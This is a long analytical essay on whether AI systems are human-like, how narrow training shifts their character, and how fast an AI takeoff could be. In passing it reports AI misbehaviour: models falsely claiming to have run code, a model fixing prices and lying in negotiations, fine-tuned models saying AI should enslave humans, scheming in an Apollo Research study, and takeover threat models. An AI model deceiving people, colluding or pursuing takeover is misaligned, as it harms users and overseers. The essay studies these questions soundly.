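The largest test of behaviour appeared in Nature in 2025. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices in tasks such as gambles and memory tests. They wrote out the experiments as text and created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what each person chose.

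Centaur's average loss on people left out of the training data was 0.44, which means it typically gave about a 64% probability to the choice the person made. The original Llama had a loss of 0.58 (56%), and the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56 (57%). Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

Llama had therefore done almost as well as the specialised models before any training on these experiments, which suggests that ordinary text contains a lot of information about how people choose. But a model can predict people's choices without having a mind like theirs. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven.

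AI systems also behave like people when nobody has asked them to. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic report that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse at the same time. Developers seem to have had no reason to reward any of this, so it probably came from the human text in pretraining.

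### Human concepts and unfamiliar methods

How closely a network's internal workings resemble human thinking is harder to measure. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with simpler components they could interpret, and followed which ones affected the answer. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

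When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This was not the method it had used, because it had learned to explain addition from training text full of explanations that people wrote for one another. The mismatch is partly human-like, because psychologists have found that people also give plausible but wrong accounts of their own thinking. The researchers said their tracing methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

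How models represent character is better evidence of their likeness to humans. Marks and colleagues review studies that identified patterns of activity in models for traits such as sarcasm and secrecy. The same patterns appear when a model processes text about people with the trait and when it answers as an AI assistant, and strengthening a pattern makes the assistant show that trait. Another study found a direction of activity that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction existed before the model was trained as an assistant, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

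Training a model as an assistant adds some new patterns, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate how human-like a model's internals are.

### Uneven abilities

AI differs most from people in which tasks are easy for it. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person applying the rule letter by letter would do about equally well on both. The gap makes sense for a network that learned by predicting text.

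In a 2023 study of 758 business consultants, participants could not easily tell which tasks suited GPT-4. When the tasks did suit it, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12% more of them and worked 25% faster. On a task that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

Marks and colleagues give stranger examples. Models good at advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its private reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, but its reply to the user called this incorrect before correcting the mistake. They compare such errors to a novelist who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C and has a scientist in the novel say so. The scientist is meant to be a competent human, but the novelist lacks the ability to write one. This explanation may be right,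 but it makes their view harder to test, because human-like behaviour counts for it and odd behaviour rarely counts against it.

### Narrow training and broad changes in character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, although orthogonality might suggest that developers could change one of an AI's goals and leave the rest alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o never did so on the selected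 questions.

In one comparison, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it in order to teach a security class, and the broad change almost disappeared. The code itself therefore mattered less than what it implied about whoever wrote it. Someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, and the network had apparently learned this association from text.

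Researchers at OpenAI then found a pattern of activity in the model that largely controlled the effect. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour, and training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's usual character.

These results fit Cannell's forecast better than they fit the idea of a mind with one arbitrary goal. Good and bad traits seem to group together in AI roughly as they do in people. This is only partly reassuring, because a small mistake in training can change far more than the developers intended. The results are still consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally easy to produce.

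Another experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that an assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the assistant would solve an easy problem about dice. If it landed tails, the assistant would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It favored the outcome the assistant would prefer in many of the 50 versions they tried. Before assistant training, the same network typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

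### Knowing human values and wanting them

In a parable by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish left out that she should be unhurt, along with many other things that people value without saying so.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 was evidence against part of this worry. It usually did what users meant, and it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Yudkowsky's institute had treated writing down a function that makes this distinction as a hard problem in its own right, but developers could now get a rough version by asking a language model. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the institute had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

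Some good quotations supported his view. In a 2017 talk, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because it was ordered to fill a cauldron, a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Another colleague, Rob Bensinger, later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

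Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was making it want those things, and that the complexity of human values mattered because it made the right goals a smaller target. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which do nothing about the main problem. His defenders add that experience will correct an AI's false beliefs but not its bad preferences, because an AI with mistaken beliefs about physics will fail at physics, while one that doesn't care about people can do physics perfectly well.

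A more formal version of the reply assumes that training produces the simplest goal that fits the data, with simplicity measured against what the model already knows. Suppose two goals earn the same reward in training. If the wanted goal takes a bits to describe and the unwanted one takes b, the odds of getting the wanted one are

2^(b − a) to 1

If the wanted goal takes 100 bits to specify and a rival goal takes 90, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the wanted goal. A model that understands the world better might need only 30 and 20 bits, but the difference is still 10 bits, so the odds stay the same. Better understanding helps only if it saves more bits on the wanted goal than on its rivals.

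Barnett and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Barnett was right that one difficulty had shrunk and that the institute's writers had stressed it, but Yudkowsky was right that this does not show what a model's goals are. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise a business's profits. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, though a model like this can easily explain why both are wrong.

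Programmers would have had to write a seed AI's goal before it understood people. Soares accepted that any worry based on a mathematically simple seed AI with little exposure to humanity would not apply to language models, though he did not remember people relying on that worry. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks it matters whether an AI learns concepts before its motives form. Evolution could not have made humans want to spread their genes as such, because for most of history they had no concept of a gene. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty early in training, so later training can give them motives based on those concepts, though it may not.

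### A human-like character or an alien actor

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training. As Carlsmith summarises the argument, the world that a superintelligence with such drives would most want contains almost nothing people value, and the superintelligence would be able to create that world. On this view, a friendly chatbot is like an alien actor playing a human part. A network can predict a kind person's words without being kind, just as an actor can play drunk without being drunk.

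Marks and colleagues mostly treat the assistant as a character. Pretraining teaches a network to simulate many kinds of people, and later training selects and refines one of them. At one extreme, the network has no aims of its own and the character's motives explain everything. At the other, the network is like an alien actor with aims of its own, playing the character. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, if developers trained a model to deny knowing about a recent event, it could learn to play someone who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops before the event. In the second case, the system would mislead users even though no character was lying.

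The evidence does not settle which view is right. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. An actor with firm plans of its own might have shown some sign of them there. But the coin-flip result shows that assistant training affects more than just one character's lines. The two views also predict much the same behaviour until an AI has a real opportunity to gain something by dropping the role, so years of helpful conversations are weaker evidence than they seem.

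Carlsmith thinks pessimists often count alarming incidents as evidence and ignore the many cases where models behave well in unfamiliar situations. In most of the bad incidents so far, the model was pursuing something people can recognise, such as finishing its task or avoiding harm. But he found some of the model reasoning published in a study of scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI strange enough to suggest an alien mind. He also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look alien if researchers fully understood them.

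Carlsmith doubts that unfamiliar motives would make disaster inevitable. An AI that reshapes the world according to its own values may need exactly the right values, but an AI that follows instructions only has to reject dangerous actions reliably. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, and are still reliable enough for many uses. However, it would be harder to predict when unfamiliar motives might fail, and he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on them in AIs smarter than humans.

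### What reinforcement learning may change

Most of the reasons for expecting human-like AI come from pretraining on human text. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would do it. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without training on any human games.

Language models are first trained on human text, and the effect of later training with rewards depends on how much it teaches them that is new. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much it does. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests that later training mainly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

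There are some signs that AI reasoning is becoming less human-like. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it had trained to reason using only reinforcement learning. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its written reasoning began to mix languages. When DeepSeek rewarded a related model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly, so the most effective reasoning was a little less like what a person would write.

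It is also uncertain what motives rewards produce. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander imagines a child whose parents punish it for stealing a cookie. The child might learn never to steal, or to steal only when nobody will find out. Young children are bad at judging when they will get caught, so the child might learn the first rule and keep it for life. Yudkowsky gave what he called a facile answer, that the Soviet Union had tried to remake people through reward and punishment and had failed. He thought that a child's moral development depends heavily on innate instincts, which an AI would lack. The characters a language model learns in pretraining might partly substitute for those instincts, but much longer training on rewards could gradually erase them.

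Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their view predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training. They think the view could fail if developers train AI for work with no human equivalent, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once from raw sensor data. Future models will also learn from more and more text about earlier AI systems, and may resemble those systems more than they resemble people. One study found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse.

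## What each route implied about the speed of takeoff

Most early risk writers thought the speed of takeoff would depend heavily on the route. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years to decades. The speed matters because people will have a better chance of correcting an AI's motives if it stays near human level for years than if it passes that level in weeks.

### Bostrom's relation, route by route

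In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of takeoff with a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to raise the system's intelligence by one more step.

Suppose people supply a constant effort c, and the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence, I. With recalcitrance R, intelligence rises at the rate (c + I)/R. While I is small, people do nearly all the work and progress is steady. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system contributes more than everyone else. From then on, growth is roughly exponential if R stays constant, linear if R doubles whenever I does, and faster than exponential if R falls.

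Biological enhancement has a very slow feedback loop. An enhanced child might grow up to improve the selection methods, but each cycle takes over 20 years. Brain-computer interfaces and networks would also progress gradually, because they still depend on the human brain, which nobody can redesign.

The speed of a takeoff through brain emulation depends on whether computing, scanning or modelling is ready last. If computing is last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and they will improve as computers get cheaper. If scanning or modelling is last, computers may already be fast and cheap when the first emulation works, so companies could run many copies almost at once. In Sandberg's 2014 simulation, computing came last in 56% of the successful scenarios, which would make a gradual start slightly more likely than an abrupt one.

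Bostrom thought AI could be the most abrupt route. A program might have every necessary part except one and seem unimpressive until someone supplied the missing insight. It could then go quickly from well below human level to well above it. He judged a slow takeoff unlikely overall.

### Unused hardware and unread text

Shulman and Sandberg examined the effect of spare hardware in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). Suppose a computer fast enough to run a human-level AI costs $1 million, but the software arrives ten years later. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, $1 million will then buy about 100 such computers. An investor with $1 billion could run 100,000 AIs, all on AI research. If hardware is the last obstacle instead, the first human-level AI will need one of the best computers in the world, and few others could run at the same time.

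Bostrom added that once an AI could read well, it might quickly absorb the knowledge people had written down over centuries.

Scaled deep learning used up much of both reserves early, so neither was left intact for a later AI to discover. Developers trained language models on a large part of the internet when the models were still far below human level, and bought as many chips as they could afford.

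But training creates a new reserve of hardware. Training GPT-3 took as many operations as running it for about 9,500 years at the speed of conversation. If the training lasted a month, the same chips could afterwards have run around 115,000 copies at that speed, assuming they ran the model as efficiently as they trained it. When a model becomes good enough to do AI research, its developer will therefore already own enough computers to run a very large number of copies as researchers.

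### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, in person in 2011, and in other writings up to 2013. Yudkowsky expected that one AI would probably improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else and could produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the economy around them to improve together, with no single project far ahead.

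Hanson also expected fast growth. He argued from economic history, in which output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. Growth in each new age was therefore roughly 70 to 250 times faster than in the one before. Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The dispute was mainly about whether the gains would stay concentrated in one place.

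Yudkowsky expected most of the progress to come from a few deep insights, so the team that found them could get far ahead of everyone else. He also thought it would be very hard for AIs with different designs to share what they learned. Hanson answered that the many small improvements a technology needs spread through trade and imitation. He expected designs to converge as the field matured, which would make sharing easier.

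### Who predicted better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, compared the debate's side predictions with later events to assess whose view would have made those events less surprising.

| Disputed point | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulation? | Probably AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, with little weight |
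| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Accumulated knowledge and computing power | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Much less than a good design | Yes | Unclear |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Many, mostly small | Probably Hanson |

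The reviewer concluded that Hanson did slightly better overall. Yudkowsky has also claimed that the rise of simple, general networks such as GPT-3 fits his side of the debate, but the reviewer could not find a clear prediction of this in the text.

Some of the verdicts are open to challenge. To show that sharing is easy, the reviewer pointed out that developers can average the parameters of two image generators and get a working model. This works when both descend from the same trained network, but Yudkowsky had been discussing the harder case of AIs that form their concepts independently. Also, people rather than AIs do most of this sharing, and the leading companies keep their best designs secret.

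In the comments, one reader thought the reviewer had misjudged some of the evidence. Another argued that if people still dispute a prediction after its time has passed, it may have been too vague to count, and compared such writing to astrology.

The more serious limitation is that none of the seven points tests the main claim, because Yudkowsky expected the sudden phase to begin only after AI became good at improving AI. Until then, the world could look much as Hanson described even if Yudkowsky were right about what came next. The results do weaken Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one project to pull far ahead, because designs converged and methods spread quickly between companies.

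### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because the program played better without centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed for narrow tools, such as a Go program, to improve quickly without such knowledge.

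The reviewer thought later game-playing systems favoured Hanson, partly because DeepMind's StarCraft II system needed human data to get started. OpenAI's Dota 2 system started from random parameters and learned by playing itself, though engineers designed its rewards and scripted some of its choices. The reviewer was therefore wrong to say that it also needed human data to get started. Language models are better evidence for Hanson because they depend on human writing.

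AlphaGo Zero matters for takeoff because it could generate its own practice games and get an exact score for each one. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check offer something similar. AI research offers it only in part, because a new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Sudden gains are therefore more likely in some parts of AI research than in others.

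### Takeoff models based on economics and compute

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a sudden jump was unlikely because many people would be trying to build useful AI. Before anyone has an AI that can transform the economy, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He therefore thought slow takeoff meant that AI would change the world earlier. He did not accept the leap from chimpanzees to humans as a strong counterexample, because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers work directly on the abilities they want.

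By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has recently grown at about 3%. If a one-year doubling began before 2029, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast, however smoothly AI had improved up to then.

Davidson built a more detailed model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff from when AI can do 20% of the mental tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to when it can do all of them. The main input is the gap in effective compute between those two points. Effective compute combines the size of a training run with the efficiency of its algorithms. In the model, AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms as it takes over more tasks. Davidson gave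 about even odds that takeoff would last less than three years, and about a 10% chance of less than three months.

His best guess for the gap was a factor of about 10,000. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, the rate implied by recent data from Epoch AI, crossing it would take

ln(10,000) ÷ ln(10.7) ≈ 3.9 years

If AI doubled the yearly rate of progress, measured in orders of magnitude, closing the gap would take just under two years. The size of the gap is a guess, and it could be much smaller if one missing ability kept AI from doing many tasks.

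### When AI research feeds on itself

Suppose AI does all the AI research, on a fixed number of chips. Let S be the quality of the software, measured by how much work it gets from each chip, and let X be all the research effort so far. If each doubling of X yields r doublings of S, then

S = X^r

To double S once more, X must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. But the better software also gives the chips twice as much research work per day. Compared with the previous doubling, the next one takes

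2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance changes by the same factor with each doubling of software efficiency, and it falls only when r is above 1. The table shows how long ten doublings would take. Together they would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes a month | Ten doublings if the first takes six months |
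|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 27 years |

The speed of takeoff depends on how long the first doubling takes as well as on r. If automation makes that time short enough, software can improve a thousandfold in a few years even while progress is slowing down. For r above 1, the formula gives infinite quality in a finite time, so r must fall as the software approaches its physical limits.

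*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concluded that software has probably been improving faster than the growth in research effort needed to sustain it, which corresponds to r above 1. In a related analysis the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Over that range, each doubling could take from 0.6 to 2.8 times as long as the last. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they do not settle whether the feedback would accelerate.

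The main objection to this model is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With fixed compute, ten times the labour then gives only 3.5 times the progress. If r describes the returns to labour and compute together, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds about 1.8. At r = 1.5, each doubling would take 8% longer than the last instead of 21% less time.

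Better algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need, which relieves part of this bottleneck. But that helps less if the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace compute, using data from four leading laboratories. One version of their analysis suggested that labour could replace compute easily, but another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that it could hardly replace it at all.

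### What two laboratories' records show

By 2026, researchers could measure the early part of this feedback directly. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

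Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

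Lorica (2026) lists several limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so gains on messier work may be smaller. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

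Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Suppose half of normal progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times the labour, because easy ideas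 run out sooner at the higher pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, though people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of this acceleration. A company whose researchers become faster has reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays on its old trend, but only three times if that compute triples too. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but compute for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback still exists, but it depends more on buying chips, which is slower than copying software.

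OpenAI's evidence concerns individual tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, but OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments. A November post with the same main title (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on code for running models.

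Such unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If agents make 80% of research work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of only about 3.6 times. If agents later learned to speed up the remaining 20% as much, the overall speed-up would jump from 3.6 to 10 times.

### How far the forecasts differ

METR's result surprised many forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used a model that put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive version.

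The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this as an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The panel of experts and skilled forecasters polled in April and May 2026 gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050, but it answered before the METR assessment came out.

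Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that these forecasts tend to combine. Davidson treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The speed-up counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. But a bottleneck could still appear once progress is several times faster than today, and some algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs. Davidson thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

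### A slow approach, but not necessarily a slow takeoff

Scaling gave good reasons to expect a gradual approach to human level. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew, each large advance cost more than the last, and several companies stayed close to one another in capability. This pattern fits what Christiano and Hanson expected much better than it fits the idea that one program would jump ahead after a single insight.

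But the smooth curves came from a period when people did nearly all the research. They can't be used to estimate r once AI takes over that work, and software can improve without waiting for a new data centre. Inferring a slow takeoff from smooth scaling meant extending the trend past the crossover, where Bostrom's relation gives a reason to expect the trend to change.

The route still makes a takeoff of a few hours look unlikely. A seed AI could have rewritten its own code and run the new version at once, whereas a major improvement to a language model usually requires a new training run of weeks or months. Agents can improve faster in other ways, such as through better tools and instructions, but so far these have supplemented training rather than replaced it. Takeoff over several months to a few years fits the present evidence better than takeoff in a day or over several decades, though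 r is uncertain enough that it could take longer or somewhat less time.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that this reasoning may apply to the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come from an undiscovered learning method closer to the human brain's, rather than from language models. His main evidence is that people invented language, science and industry without a more advanced species to learn from. He guesses that only zero to 30 person-years of research might separate a version of this AI that seems irrelevant from one that is superintelligent.

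Spare hardware would then matter again. If one such mind could run on a single H100 chip, the Colossus 2 data centre could run about 1.5 million of them. Progress in language models would have given little warning, because such a mind would be based on a different technology.

Language models have kept improving since 2025, which is evidence against the claim that they are near their limits but does not rule out a better method. If language-model agents are already doing most AI research before that method is found, they may discover it themselves, and the jump would start from a much higher level than today's. Byrnes's scenario is most dangerous if the new method comes soon, while people still do most of the work of noticing and controlling what AI can do.

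## How the forecasters revised or defended their views after 2020

After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, forecasters who had expected a route other than scaled deep learning had to decide which of their conclusions still held. Yudkowsky has discussed this the most, and the route he expected differed more than most from the one AI took.

### Yudkowsky on neural networks, from 2008 to 2023

In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky noted that neural networks had failed to produce real AI for 30 years. He drew no firm conclusion from that, but he objected to people still calling them revolutionary. In the comments, he wrote that he was "no fan of neurons". He did admire one robot that ran on a network of about twenty neurons, because its builders had written a separate equation for each neuron and knew how the network worked.

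In his book chapter on AI and global risk, published the same year, he objected instead that nobody could tell how neural networks reached their decisions, and that the people who had improved them had not been thinking about long-term safety. He dreaded that researchers would end up with powerful, mature techniques that could produce a dangerous AI but not a safe one, and would have to redo decades of work.

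In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo said he thought Yudkowsky's early work had relied too much on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky said that AlphaZero and "the entire deep learning revolution" had shifted his views a lot. He had focused on self-improvement because it was an interesting route for AI progress and his strongest reply to Hanson, and he had missed a "more boring" route. When he and Hanson debated in 2008, few people talked about making progress on a problem by using 10,000 AI chips.

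Yudkowsky described this as a correct argument about the wrong subject. His claims about self-improving AI could still be true, but other things had happened first. Ngo answered that the old argument had an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant, and that the argument was incorrect with this premise included. Yudkowsky agreed and said the lesson was to state such premises. Ngo's description is fairer to readers of the old texts, who learned from them both what to expect from AI and what would follow if an AI could rewrite itself.

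Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he had always meant self-improvement as a way for AGI to go far beyond human level, rather than as the way to reach it. His early texts support this only in part. In the 2002 paper, programmers supply nearly all of the seed AI's general intelligence, but the program starts helping with its own design while still well below human level.

In another conversation from the same series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it". Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of any particular predictions, and said he could rarely make them from his model of the future.

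GPT-3 had not convinced Yudkowsky that a much larger version would match a person. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he guessed that such a model would be "not much better" than what he imagined GPT-4 to be. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he said in an interview that it was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought the approach would go. In a TED talk that year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as large as the transformer, which allowed that the existing method might be enough.

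### What Yudkowsky defended

Yudkowsky still holds that compute can substitute for understanding. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagines giving programmers in 1960 an unlimited computer. They knew so little about minds that their quickest way to AGI might have been to rerun evolution, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. He estimates that gradient descent has brought the requirement about ten orders of magnitude closer to the compute needed to run a single brain, which would put it near 10³³ operations. More knowledge would lower it further. At the extreme, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer.

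This account explains why scaling worked without giving up the belief that intelligence depends on ideas. It is also hard to refute, because any success achieved with a lot of hardware can be explained as a substitute for knowledge that nobody has yet. But Yudkowsky used it to make a forecast that events could contradict. He wrote that if deep learning is still the leading method when superintelligence arrives, it will be because superintelligence arrived too soon, probably before about 2040, for anyone to find a better method.

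Yudkowsky has also kept his argument about opacity. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. One is that people cannot see into a powerful AI well enough to check its outputs or be sure of its aims. Another is that training alone will not make it safe, because an AI that does dangerous work will meet situations unlike those in its training.

The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares discusses the opacity of modern AI early in its argument, in a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". "Grown" refers to training by gradient descent. *Resources for Chapter 2*, the chapter's online supplement, explains that modern AIs run as code but differ from handcrafted software and violate many of the assumptions people make about their inventions. When asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares tied his answer to "anything remotely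 like modern methods" and the present lack of understanding. His warning, at least as he put it there, therefore depends on the route taken to superhuman AI.

Researchers have partly explained how several neural networks work. Anthropic, for example, has described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Some readers therefore object that Yudkowsky exaggerates when he says nobody knows what happens inside these networks, but such partial explanations are not enough to check an AI's aims.

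In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier objects more broadly that Yudkowsky and his institute have reached the same conclusion about today's AI even though it differs from what he imagined in 2008 in its design, training and what it needs to improve. She credits him with admitting he was wrong to be so sceptical of neural networks. She also argues that growing AI from data could count against his pessimism.

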